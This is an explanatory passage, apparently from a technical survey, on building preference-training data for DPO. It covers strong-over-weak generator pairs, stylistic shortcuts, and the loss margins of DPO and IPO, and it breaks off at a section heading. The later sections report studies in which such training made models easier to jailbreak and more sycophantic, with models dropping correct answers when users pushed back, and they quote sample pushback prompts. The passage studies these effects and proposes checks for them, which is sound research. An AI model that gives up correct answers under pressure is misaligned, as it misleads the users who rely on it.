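Geng and colleagues tested the approach in practice on Tülu 3, an open training recipe in which large models answer 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scores the answers. The scoring alone costs about $10,000. They kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
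|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

Training on the cheap pairs worked as well as training on the expensive ones. Qwen 3B's average score was 57.5, almost the same as the starting model's, but it was much better at maths. It scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark and the starting model scored 31.2, so part of the improvement there may have come from imitating a stronger model. Qwen 1.5B averaged only 45.8, but it also beat the starting model on MATH, with 41.6. Imitation can hardly explain the whole effect of Qwen 1.5B's answers, though. Training on them raised the starting model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 76.0 to 79.8, even though Qwen 1.5B itself scored only 66.2.

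The size rule holds on average but often fails on individual prompts. GPT-4o picked the larger model's answer in 80.5 percent of the 3B-over-1.5B pairs. If the smaller model's answer was actually better in every disagreement, about a fifth of the labels are wrong. If the disagreements instead came from close pairs on which judges split 60/40 for the larger model, about half the dataset is contested (0.195 / 0.4 = 0.49). GPT-4o also makes mistakes, so the true share could fall outside this range. Either way, many of these pairs don't meet the definition of clear-cut. This did little harm in training, since relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o's choices gave an average score of 62.9, no better than the size rule.

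Geng and colleagues then paired each of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with every other, which gave 21 datasets. GPT-4o rated 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, and the gap for each pair was the difference between the two models' average ratings. Benchmark results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. Two datasets made the 8B starting model worse. Both used the 72B model's responses as the preferred ones, and the rejected responses came from the 32B model in one and the 14B model in the other. The gaps were small, and the rejected responses were much better than anything the starting model would write. Geng and colleagues suspect that training taught the model to avoid good behaviour, and they observed that the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses fell.

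### What happened in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Olmo 3 models, describes the same problem. Using better generators for the preference data improved the rejected responses along with the chosen ones, so the contrast between them shrank, as did the gains from preference training. Making the rejected responses worse restored the contrast and the gains.

The reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, supplied a related piece of evidence. By that stage, further imitation of Qwen 3 32B's reasoning made the model worse. The developers could still use the same responses by pairing each one with a response from Qwen 3 0.6B. They filtered the chosen responses by topic and removed those in which the model identified itself as a different one. They left the rejected responses unfiltered, on the grounds that a faulty answer may give a useful contrast. The final dataset had 200,000 prompts:

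| Category | Prompts | Largest source |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and precise instructions | 65,314 | WildChat (40,701) |
| Prompts not used in earlier fine-tuning | 33,867 | UltraFeedback (32,778) |
| Coding | 23,384 | Dolci Instruct Python Algorithms (13,236) |
| Science | 21,276 | OpenThoughts3 Science (19,023) |
| Other | 20,830 | FLAN (19,660) |
| Maths | 19,370 | Tülu 3 Persona MATH (10,657) |
| Safety | 11,881 | WildJailbreak (5,616) |
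| Multilingual | 4,078 | Aya (4,078) |

A 32-billion-parameter model should give a better answer than a 0.6-billion-parameter one on nearly every maths or coding prompt. Size is a less reliable guide on safety prompts. If the small model refuses a borderline request and the large one complies, choosing the winner by size marks compliance as better, regardless of which response people would prefer.

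The scores before and after DPO were mostly encouraging:

| Benchmark | 7B before | 7B after | 32B before | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 81.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 69.1 | 78.6 |
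| IFEval (precise instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 80.6 |

Performance on IFEval dropped even though chat and precise instructions made up the largest part of the data. Reinforcement learning later raised the 32B model's score to 89.0. These before-and-after figures measure the effect of the whole stage and don't separate the effect of the contrast from that of the prompts. The developers chose the prompt mix through experiments on the non-reasoning version, which took less compute.

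### Many samples and a judge

A dataset builder with a good reward model can sample many responses to a prompt from one model, score them all, and pair a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one. If the prompt asks why ice floats, one response might explain that water expands as it freezes and so becomes less dense, while another might say that cold things are lighter. The reward model should score the first much higher.

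Researchers usually pair the best response with the worst. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that this works less well as more responses are sampled per prompt. They drew 200 responses per prompt and selected seven: the highest- and lowest-scoring, the one nearest the mean, and those nearest one and two standard deviations (σ) on either side of it. Pairing these in every possible way gave 21 datasets, and they trained four models on each. The table shows the results when the chosen response was the highest-scoring one, given as length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares the model's answers with a reference model's.

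| Rejected response | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| 2σ below the mean | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| 1σ below | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| Mean | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| 1σ above | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| 2σ above | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

Training worked best when the rejected response was bad but not the worst available. For three of the four models, though, any rejected response from the mean down to 2σ below it worked better than the lowest-scoring one, so avoiding both extremes matters more than the exact position. Xiao and colleagues observed that pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss but not the best results, and they suspect overfitting. Their practical method pairs the highest-scoring of all the samples with the lowest-scoring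 of a random five. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five averages about 1.2σ below the mean, while the lowest of 200 averages about 2.7σ below.

How reliably this method produces a clear winner depends on the accuracy of the reward model. The reward at a position such as 2σ below the mean also depends on how widely rewards vary for that prompt. For two prompts that Xiao and colleagues plot, σ was 0.0042 and 0.0097 on the same reward scale, so the same positions gave one pair less than half the gap of the other. Keeping only pairs with large gaps therefore requires an absolute threshold as well. Even that won't remove every contested pair, because reward models can score the two responses in a contested pair as far apart as those in a pair with high annotator agreement.

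### Checking the winners

A builder can check the output of any of these methods by showing people a random sample of pairs without telling them which response is supposed to win. Proving that a single pair is clear-cut takes dozens of votes, but checking a whole dataset takes only one vote per sampled pair. If 300 pairs are each judged by a different competent judge and all 300 judgments favour the intended winner, the builder can be 95 percent confident that judges disagree with fewer than 1 percent of the labels, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. Contested pairs that split judges 60/40 can then make up at most 2.5 percent of the dataset, because each has a 40 percent chance of producing a disagreement.

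### The gap or the chosen response

Geng and colleagues found that once the chosen responses are about as good as the starting model's own, improving them further adds little. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They used a reward model to rank five responses per prompt from best to worst. On UltraFeedback prompts, when the rejected response was always the worst, improving the chosen one from "low" to "best" raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen response was always the best, worsening the rejected one from "high" to "worst" raised the win rate only from 33.6 to 36.5.

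In the first of those comparisons, the gap between the chosen and rejected responses widens as the chosen response improves, so Pan and colleagues also varied the gap and the quality of the chosen response separately. Improving the chosen response added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held about constant. Widening the gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical.

The choice of benchmark explains part of the conflict. Pan and colleagues base their main comparison on AlpacaEval 2, which rewards a good chat style that a model can learn by imitation. Supervised fine-tuning on the best responses alone reached 35.8, almost as high as DPO. On their four other benchmarks, moving from "low" to "best" chosen responses raised scores by about 3 points on average, and moving from "high" to "worst" rejected responses raised them by about 2. Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks,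 so AlpacaEval had less effect on their result. But this doesn't fully explain the conflict, because on a smaller set of prompts from Open Assistant 2, the chosen response mattered far more than the rejected one on the other benchmarks too.

The range of gaps probably matters as well. Geng and colleagues also found that widening the gap stops helping beyond a certain point. If even the "small" gaps of Pan and colleagues were past that point, their result is what delta learning would predict. The two groups measured gaps with different judges on different scales, so readers can't tell from the published numbers whether those gaps were past it.

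One disagreement remains whatever the scale. Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than the chosen responses it trains on. Yet the starting model gained 2.1 points from Qwen 1.5B's answers, which came from a model 11.4 points worse than itself. Their own formula leaves room for this. They show that a model which fully minimizes the DPO loss multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to

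(frequency among chosen responses / frequency among rejected responses)^(1/β)

At β = 0.1, a response that is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones has its weight multiplied by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A model trained this way exaggerates the difference between the two sets instead of copying the chosen set, as also happened with the bold headings.

The results on rejected responses are easier to reconcile. Pan and colleagues got their best UltraFeedback scores by using the worst response as the rejected one, while Xiao and colleagues advise against this. The worst of five candidates is usually a poor answer, but the worst of 200 may be an outlier.

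Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge to delta learning in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They started with the preference data made for OLMo 2 1B, in which many models wrote the responses and an AI judge ranked them. They then made new versions of the data, each with all the responses rewritten by a single pair of models. The original data raised the model's average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.14 on average. Geng and colleagues had reported a gain of 5.0 points for the 7B model of the same family when it was trained to prefer responses from Qwen 2.5 3B to those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The experiments differ in the size of the trained model, the generators and the benchmarks, and it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

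Curci and colleagues blame stylistic differences between the two fixed generators, which a model can learn instead of quality. To test this without a judge, they drew responses from nine models, grouped into three tiers by benchmark scores, and always preferred the response from the higher tier. Compared with using a single pair of models, this raised the average gain from 0.82 to 2.00 points for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.55 to 1.45 for Qwen2 1.5B, but did not help Mistral 7B. All the results were well below those from the judged data. *Olmo 3* also favours combining the approaches, since pairs ranked by an AI judge and strong-over-weak pairs each gave its non-reasoning model something the other lacked.

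## What clear pairs teach by accident

A large model's answers differ from a small model's in more than quality. They may be longer, contain more bullet points or open with a different word. If the large model writes every chosen response and the small one writes every rejected response, any such difference predicts the label. DPO raises the probability of whatever separates the two sets, so a model can reduce its training loss by copying the large model's style without answering any better.

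### Recognizing the source

Models are easy to tell apart by their writing. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on responses from five commercial chat models. It identified the right model for 97.1 percent of new responses, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Delta learning uses two models from the same family, which are harder to tell apart. Even so, for pairs drawn from four sizes of Qwen 2.5, the classifier was right 63.1 to 85.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

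Standardizing the responses does little to hide which model wrote them. When the researchers told four open models to write one paragraph of at most 100 words, accuracy at identifying the source fell only from 96.3 to 93.0 percent, and a ban on formatting lowered it to 91.4. It stayed above 90 percent even after another model had rephrased the responses. But responses that one model wrote under different sampling settings were almost indistinguishable, with accuracies between 50.0 and 59.6 percent. A dataset builder who draws both responses in a pair from one model therefore avoids most signs of the source, but needs some other way to choose the preferred response.

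### How well one habit predicts the label

Curci and colleagues calculate how often a classifier could identify the chosen response from a single feature, such as whether a response contains bullet points. Let q_c be the share of the chosen generator's responses that have the feature, and q_r the share of the rejected generator's. The classifier bets on the feature that is more common among chosen responses and guesses when the two responses don't differ. Its accuracy is

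accuracy = 1/2 + |q_c − q_r| / 2

Suppose the large model, which writes the chosen responses, uses bullet points in 80 percent of them, and the small model, which writes the rejected ones, uses them in 30 percent. Consider a classifier that uses no information about the responses except whether they have bullet points. It picks the response that has them and guesses when both or neither do. Only the chosen response has them in 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent, of pairs, and the classifier gets all of these right. Both or neither have them in 38 percent, and guessing gets half of these right, which adds 19 points. In the remaining 6 percent only the rejected response has them, and the classifier is wrong. Its accuracy is therefore 56 + 19 = 75 percent.

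Collecting more pairs doesn't help. The 80 and 30 percent are properties of the two models, so examples of the shortcut increase in proportion to the number of pairs.

The figure for a whole dataset can also understate shortcuts that are stronger within parts of it. Suppose half the prompts are maths and half are chat. The large model uses bullets in 10 percent of its maths answers and 90 percent of its chat answers, and the small model does the reverse. Each uses bullets half the time overall, so the formula gives 50 percent for the full dataset. Within maths or chat alone it gives 90 percent, and a language model can distinguish maths prompts from chat prompts.

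With a pool of generators, the difference in the formula becomes an average over all the pairs of models the builder uses. If three equally common pairs of models have differences of +50, −30 and −20 points, the average is zero and bullet points no longer predict the label. This works only if whoever picks the winner looks only at quality and the habit is unrelated to quality across the pool. If better models generally write longer answers, length will predict the label however many models the builder adds. The builder also has to mix models within each type of prompt.

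Using several generators doesn't always prevent a response's source from predicting whether it is preferred. *Style over Substance* (2026) examines a benchmark of preferences between descriptions of emotions, in which two different generators wrote the responses in every pair. A classifier given only the names of the two models scored 65.5 out of 100, about as well as trained judges with 7 billion parameters, while one given only the lengths of the responses scored 56.1. Shuffling the models' names lowered the first classifier's score to 47.3. The names were informative because some models won more often than others.

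### What happened in training

When trained on single-pair data, OLMo 2 1B lost about 0.1 points on average across five generator pairs, with results ranging from −0.88 to +0.67. It gained about 4.8 points when trained on the original OLMo 2 data. Curci and colleagues trained six other models, using Qwen3 4B for the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B for the rejected ones. The table shows the change in each model's average over seven benchmarks.

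| Trained model | Original data | Single generator pair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +1.64 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | −1.02 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | +1.14 | −2.99 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | −0.71 |
| Aya 23 8B | +1.77 | +0.76 |

The original data did better every time. But it came from more generators than the single-pair data did, and a judge also looked at its responses, so these comparisons can't show how much diversity contributed.

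The training curves pointed to the opposite ranking. Reward accuracy, the share of training pairs on which the model's implied reward favours the chosen response, was about 27 percent higher with single-pair data, and the margins were also larger. Both normally indicate that training is going well, but benchmark scores improved little or not at all. One would expect this if the model had found an easy way to tell the responses apart.

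Length was an obvious candidate, since the chosen response was longer in 82 percent of the Qwen3 pairs and 87 percent of the Gemma 2 pairs, compared with 55 percent in the original data. But when OLMo 2 7B wrote the chosen responses and OLMo 2 1B wrote the rejected ones, the chosen response was longer only 48 percent of the time, and training on this data still lowered the model's average score by 0.88 points.

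Curci and colleagues built a classifier that ignores length and uses 11 formatting features of answers to school maths problems, including bold text, numbered lists and boxed results. For one of the OLMo 2 generator pairs, it ranked a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one 83 percent of the time. For another generator pair, which the researchers picked as an extreme case, it did so 100 percent of the time. A shortcut was therefore available, at least in maths, but this doesn't prove that the trained models used it. The researchers didn't try removing the features, because the relevant ones differ between domains and nobody can list them all in advance.

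Their indirect test was the nine-model pool, which had no judge. It raised average scores for three of four trained models, but most of the improvement was on IFEval. Qwen1.5 4B gained 9.1 points on IFEval and lost an average of 0.9 on the other six benchmarks. A smaller pool, which mixed seven of the models from the single-pair experiments, improved on the single pairs by at most 0.4 points.

The design of the pools may explain why the repair was only partial. In the smaller pool, each model wrote only chosen responses or only rejected ones. In the larger one, the three middle-ranked models wrote both kinds, but the top three still wrote only chosen responses and the bottom three only rejected ones. This made the shortcut harder to learn, but a classifier that recognized all nine models would still have identified every chosen response.

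### Why single pairs worked elsewhere

Geng and colleagues had matched two judged datasets using a single pair of generators, with Qwen 2.5 3B's responses preferred over those of the 1.5B model. The choice of benchmarks doesn't explain the conflict. Curci and colleagues scored OLMo 2 1B on IFEval, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and a subset of MATH, nearly the same four tests on which OLMo 2 7B gained an average of 6.1 points in the earlier work.

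The trained models differed more. Geng and colleagues got their large gains from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that had been through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. None of the models that Curci and colleagues trained matched these in both size and stage. OLMo 2 1B was at the same stage but much smaller, and their 7B and 8B models were finished chat models, which even the original data improved by less than two points.

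Length may also have affected the results. In the successful Qwen 2.5 data, the chosen responses averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777, probably because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the limit. A model that picked up on this difference would have learned to write less or to stop repeating itself, whereas from the Qwen3 and Gemma 2 data it would have learned to write more. Length can't explain the poor results with the OLMo 2 generators, whose responses were about equally long.

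The choice of generators isn't a full explanation either. The Olmo 3 developers succeeded with preferred responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, but Curci and colleagues got little benefit from the same two models. Training OLMo 2 1B on the Qwen 2.5 data that worked for the 7B model would be the most informative experiment, but neither group reports it.

Later work adds evidence on both sides. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on pairs from two weaker models. It improved about as much in maths as when it was trained on pairs of DeepSeek-R1 solutions with checked answers. When stronger models generated the chosen responses, results on science and programming improved further, although the training problems were all maths.

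*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that training Qwen3 8B to prefer a 7B search model's outputs over those of its 3B sibling lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a question-answering benchmark. The suspected reason is that the two search models were trained with different language models simulating the search engine, so they differed in habits as well as skill. A difference in size is a reasonable sign that one model is better, but it doesn't show how else the models differ.

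### Sycophancy from ordinary-looking pairs

A model's benchmark average can also rise while something the benchmarks don't measure changes. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, the model trained to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's responses over the 1.5B model's became easier to jailbreak, meaning that prompts designed to get around its refusals worked more often. Its average resistance score fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The researchers suspect that it learned this from the generators, since the 3B model scored 57.6 and the 1.5B model 71.1. But resistance also fell to 82.0 with a pair of Llama generators, even though the preferred one was harder to jailbreak, and to 79.1 with the original Tülu 3 data, so the training prompts probably explain part of the drop.

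In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) present stronger evidence about a different trait, sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They asked each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the models in the study could answer correctly. After each correct answer, the user pushed back with one of 11 challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The sycophancy rate is the share of answers that the model then changed to a wrong one.

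The rate for the non-reasoning version of OLMo-3-7B rose from 12 percent before DPO to 32 percent after it, and was 33 percent after reinforcement learning. About half of the DPO pairs had a Qwen3 32B response as the preferred answer and a Qwen3 0.6B response as the rejected one. Most of the rest used responses from 23 models, judged by GPT-4.1. The rate was 21 percent after training on only the judged half and 38 percent after training on only the strong-over-weak half.

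To find out where the increase came from, Blank and colleagues rewrote the strong-over-weak data with other generators and trained 15 models. The table shows seven of them. The log-ratio is the natural logarithm of the chosen generator's own sycophancy rate divided by the rejected generator's.

| Chosen over rejected | Generators' own rates | Log-ratio | Trained model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6% and 0.6% | 3.1 | 38.1% |
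| Qwen3 32B over 14B | 13.6% and 5.3% | 0.9 | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B over Llama 3.2 1B | 44.9% and 24.2% | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4% and 27.1% | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1% and 46.4% | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B over Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% and 44.9% | −0.6 | 5.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B over 32B | 0.6% and 13.6% | −3.1 | 0.6% |

The log-ratio accounts for 76 percent of the variation in the trained models' rates (R² = 0.76). How the two generators compare matters more than how sycophantic either one is. Qwen3 32B gave in only 13.6 percent of the time, yet it produced a model that gave in 38.1 percent of the time, because the generator it was paired with almost never did. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that DPO amplifies the ratio between chosen and rejected frequencies.

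Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, but the OLMo 2 results suggest that the trained model wasn't simply becoming more like a large model. Among the OLMo 2 generators, the smaller model was more sycophantic, and the trained model's sycophancy rate rose when the smaller model's responses were the chosen ones.

Swapping the labels on the Qwen3 data brought the rate down to 0.6 percent, but accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 56 to 39 percent, partly because the model often ran out of space before answering. The swap shows where the sycophancy came from, but it isn't a remedy.

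Individually, the pairs seem to discourage sycophancy. Only 4 percent of the examples have more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 of those. In none of the 11 does a model give in to a false claim. An AI judge found that 5.9 percent of chosen responses and 6.4 percent of rejected ones agreed with a view the user had expressed. When exactly one of the two responses endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6 percent of the time.

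Blank and colleagues therefore failed to reduce sycophancy by filtering out 60,000 examples. They chose which examples to remove by comparing how training changed the model's internal activations with the difference between the two responses in each pair. Other researchers had used this method to reduce a different unwanted behaviour by 63 percent by removing 30,000 examples. A second method was used to pick the 25,000 pairs expected to encourage sycophancy most, but training on them raised the rate by less than 3 points more than training on 25,000 random pairs. The amount of data mattered much more. Models trained on 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 random pairs had sycophancy rates of 14, 27 and 33 percent.

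Changing to another loss that pushes the model toward some responses and away from others didn't help either. All six alternatives gave rates of at least 32 percent: KTO, ORPO, SimPO, two versions of APO and a loss the paper calls IPO, though its citation for that loss isn't the work that introduced Identity Preference Optimization. Training the model only to imitate the chosen responses gave a lower rate, 21 percent.

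The result also holds for a second starting model. Tülu 3's official DPO stage, with its judged data, lowered the rate from 11 to 7 percent. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but took the responses from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, the rate rose to 27 percent. All the trained models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the measure covers only factual questions and excludes challenges that name a specific wrong answer. OLMo-3-7B gave in to those challenges 97 percent of the time both before and after DPO, so although the training made it more sensitive to mild pressure, it had little room to get worse under strong pressure.

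### Checks a builder can run

The easiest check is to test both candidate generators for sycophancy, jailbreaks, unnecessary refusals and any other trait that matters before generating any data, and compare their rates. If one gives in to pressure 20 times as often as the other, the pair is risky even if both rates are low. Blank and colleagues recommend generators with similar rates, or a judged pool of many models. The check can find differences only in traits that someone thought to test.

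Once the pairs exist, the builder can check for visible shortcuts by training a simple classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones using only countable style features, such as length, headings, bullet points and opening word. All responses to one prompt should go into the same split, so that the classifier can't score well by memorising prompts. Each domain needs its own score, since opposite shortcuts in maths and chat can cancel out in a combined score.

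An accuracy near 50 percent is reassuring about the listed features. A high accuracy needs interpretation, because some style differences reflect quality. A worked solution, for example, is longer than a bare answer and may deserve to win. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) train an AI judge to list the differences between two responses and mark each as material, such as a factual error, or immaterial, such as decorative formatting. A builder could use such a judge to find and drop pairs with no material difference.

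The style-only classifier would probably have missed the sycophancy in the Olmo 3 data because it had no visible marker. Training a second model with the labels swapped can reveal such effects. If a trait rises with the original labels and falls with the swapped ones, it comes from the contrast between the responses. If it moves the same way in both runs, it comes from something else, such as the prompts or the extra training.

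The same control is useful for interpreting benchmark gains. Lee and colleagues trained a model on pairs of maths solutions that a single generator had written. Training it to prefer correct solutions raised its score from 71.1 to 73.0, but training it to prefer incorrect ones also raised the score, to at least 71.9, so a good part of the gain did not depend on which answer was right. The swapped run has to be reasonably large, because with 10,000 pairs the sycophancy rate of OLMo-3-7B rose by only about 2 points, which a builder could easily dismiss.

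Near-miss rejected responses test whether the model has learned to recognize quality. These are copies of good responses with one error added, like the altered cyclist solution. Both versions have the same length, format and tone, so the model can't pick the better one by style. Suppose the model's implied reward picks the right response in 95 percent of ordinary held-out pairs but only 60 percent of near misses. Near misses are harder, so some drop is normal, but one this large suggests the model relies heavily on the source of each response.

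A harsher test puts the better answer in the style that usually loses. *Style over Substance* reports that trained judges scored between 20 and 42 on pairs where the model that usually wins had lost, while random guessing would have scored about 50. Adding near misses to the training data should also weaken the shortcut.

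## How label certainty acts on the training loss

Even a correctly labeled pair with no stylistic shortcut can distort a model, because the loss also determines how far apart training moves the two responses. That distance depends on how certain the label is. When every label on a pair agrees, IPO limits this distance but DPO does not.

### The margin at which each loss is lowest

For responses A and B to the same prompt, the margin is

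h = log(π(A) / π(B)) − log(π_ref(A) / π_ref(B))

Here π(A) and π_ref(A) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model write A. The two models are identical at the start, so h begins at 0. If the reference model is equally likely to write A and B, the trained model's probability of writing A is e^h times its probability of writing B. This ratio is 2.7 for a margin of 1 and 148 for a margin of 5.

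Suppose a share p of the labels on this pair favour A. With σ for the logistic function, each label for A adds −log σ(βh) to the DPO loss and each label for B adds −log σ(−βh). The average is

−p log σ(βh) − (1 − p) log σ(−βh)

The slope of this expression is β(σ(βh) − p), so the loss keeps falling until σ(βh) equals p. Solving for h gives

h = (1/β) log(p / (1 − p))

At that margin, the model's implied preference matches the share of labels. When p is 1, no finite margin produces this match, and the loss keeps falling as h grows.

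IPO uses a squared distance. A label for A adds (h − 1/(2β))², and a label for B adds (h + 1/(2β))². The average is lowest at the weighted mean of the two targets:

h = (2p − 1) / (2β)

This cannot exceed 1/(2β). The table gives both margins at β = 0.1, with the resulting odds of writing A instead of B if the reference model assigns them equal probability.

| Share for A (p) | DPO margin | DPO odds | IPO margin | IPO odds |
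|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.05 | 58 to 1 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 21.97 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 4 | 55 to 1 |
| 1 | Infinite | No limit | 5 | 148 to 1 |

With β = 0.1, DPO turns a 60/40 preference into odds of about 58 to 1, because it raises the original odds of 1.5 to the power 1/β, or 10. This follows from the training goal, which is for the model to write what people like best, while β only limits how far it may move from the reference model. For the necklace pair, the model would write the short answer, which 40 percent of people prefer, about once for every 58 times it writes the long one. At β = 1, the odds would stay at 1.5 to 1.

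IPO looks much gentler in the columns than it is, because β is on different scales in the two losses. DPO weighs the KL penalty against a reward measured in log-odds, while IPO weighs it against a probability, which can't exceed 1. Near an even split, DPO's margin is about four times IPO's at the same β. With β = 0.025, IPO's three margins become 4, 16 and 20. The first margin is then almost the same as DPO's at β = 0.1, and the two losses differ greatly only when the labels are close to unanimous. A margin of 20 also means odds of nearly 500 million to 1, so a finite target can still be extreme. Notation also varies between papers. Some write IPO's target as 1/β, and others use β for the inverse of the penalty's strength. Comparing target margins is safer than comparing values of β.

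### Why unanimous labels disable the penalty

Azar and colleagues derived IPO after tracing DPO's infinite margin to the quantity DPO maximizes. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, both DPO and ordinary RLHF (reinforcement learning on a reward model) maximize the average log-odds of winning, minus the KL penalty. Raising a response's chance of winning from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the log-odds as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91. IPO maximizes the untransformed chance of winning, which is why its name includes the word "identity".

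The KL penalty is bounded. If the reference model writes A and B half the time each, a model that always writes A has a KL divergence from it of log 2, or 0.69. At β = 10, a very strong setting, the penalty is 6.9. When everyone prefers A, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is infinite and outweighs the penalty at any β, so the best model under DPO never writes B.

IPO's reward for a response is its average chance of beating a randomly drawn one, counting a comparison with itself as one half. With only these two responses, A's reward is 0.75 and B's is 0.25. As intended, β then controls how much more often the best model writes A than B. The probability of A is σ(0.5/β), which is 99 percent at β = 0.1, 62 percent at β = 1 and 51 percent at β = 10.

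Azar and colleagues checked this on bandit problems, which have a short list of actions and no prompt. In one, the data compared each pair of three actions once, with a beating both b and c, and b beating c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had moved all the probability to a at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference when the penalty was strong. DPO also drove an action's probability to zero if the action had never won a comparison. They consider this second failure much more common in real data, since most responses appear in very few comparisons and many never win. They left tests on language models to future work.

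Ordinary RLHF has the same problem in theory but suffers less from it in practice. Developers regularize the reward model, so it never reaches the infinite gap that would fit a unanimous label perfectly. If it stops at a gap of 3, the best margin is 3/β, which is 30 at β = 0.1 and 3 at β = 1, so the developer can again control the outcome with β. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model to underfit. Regularization doesn't recover p, however, because reward models give contested pairs about the same gap as high-agreement ones. A contested pair may therefore also end up with a gap of 3.

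### A single vote looks unanimous

Many preference datasets hold one label per pair, so the recorded share for A is 1 or 0 on every pair, and the formulas above apply with p = 1 to both the minutes pair and the necklace pair. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that a typical dataset has one or a few judgments per pair, while the model has billions of parameters. A model that large can fit each label separately. They show that β then affects how quickly training approaches the extreme solution, but not the solution itself.

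Even when each pair has only one vote, disagreement can limit the margin if similar pairs have opposite labels. Suppose there are 100 pairs like the necklace one, each with a long answer, a short answer and a single vote, and 60 of the votes go to the long answer. If the model learns only a general rule about long and short answers, these votes act like 100 votes on one pair, and the margin that minimizes DPO's loss is 4.05. If it memorizes each pair separately, all 100 target margins are infinite, 40 of them in favor of the short answer. The model has less opportunity to memorize pairs in one pass through the data than in several. If a dataset has only one pair of each kind, there are no opposing labels to limit the margin. Collecting ten votes on the same pair and keeping all of them avoids this dependence on similar pairs.

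IPO can't identify a contested pair from one vote either. At β = 0.1, its target is 5 for both the necklace pair and the minutes pair. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, describes this uniform target as too high for close pairs and too low for obvious ones. IPO does add a limit on how far a single misleading vote can push the model.

DPO never reaches an infinite margin in a real training run, because the gradient shrinks as the margin h grows. For a pair with one label, the gradient is proportional to 1 − σ(βh). At β = 0.1, this factor is 0.5 at the start, 0.1 at a margin of 22 and 0.01 at a margin of 46. Training can therefore raise the margin well beyond IPO's target of 5 before the pair has little effect.

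The same formula makes DPO give more weight to pairs that the model ranks against the label. The weight is 0.88 at βh = −2, about seven times the 0.12 at βh = 2. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, are concerned about mislabelled and ambiguous pairs for this reason. A reasonably good model will usually rank a mislabelled pair correctly, so the wrong label produces a large update. Late in training, minority votes and errors can account for much of the remaining gradient. Houliston and colleagues shrink the updates on pairs whose scores differ across several reward models, and report better results than plain DPO with GPT-2 Medium, a small, old model. Their measure captures the reward models' uncertainty, which may differ from disagreement among people.

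IPO is vulnerable to wrong labels on pairs that the model already ranks firmly the other way. The slope of its squared loss keeps growing with distance from the target, while the slope of DPO's loss levels off. Under IPO, a wrong label therefore pulls harder on the model when the model's ranking is firmer.

### Smoothing the label and correcting for noise

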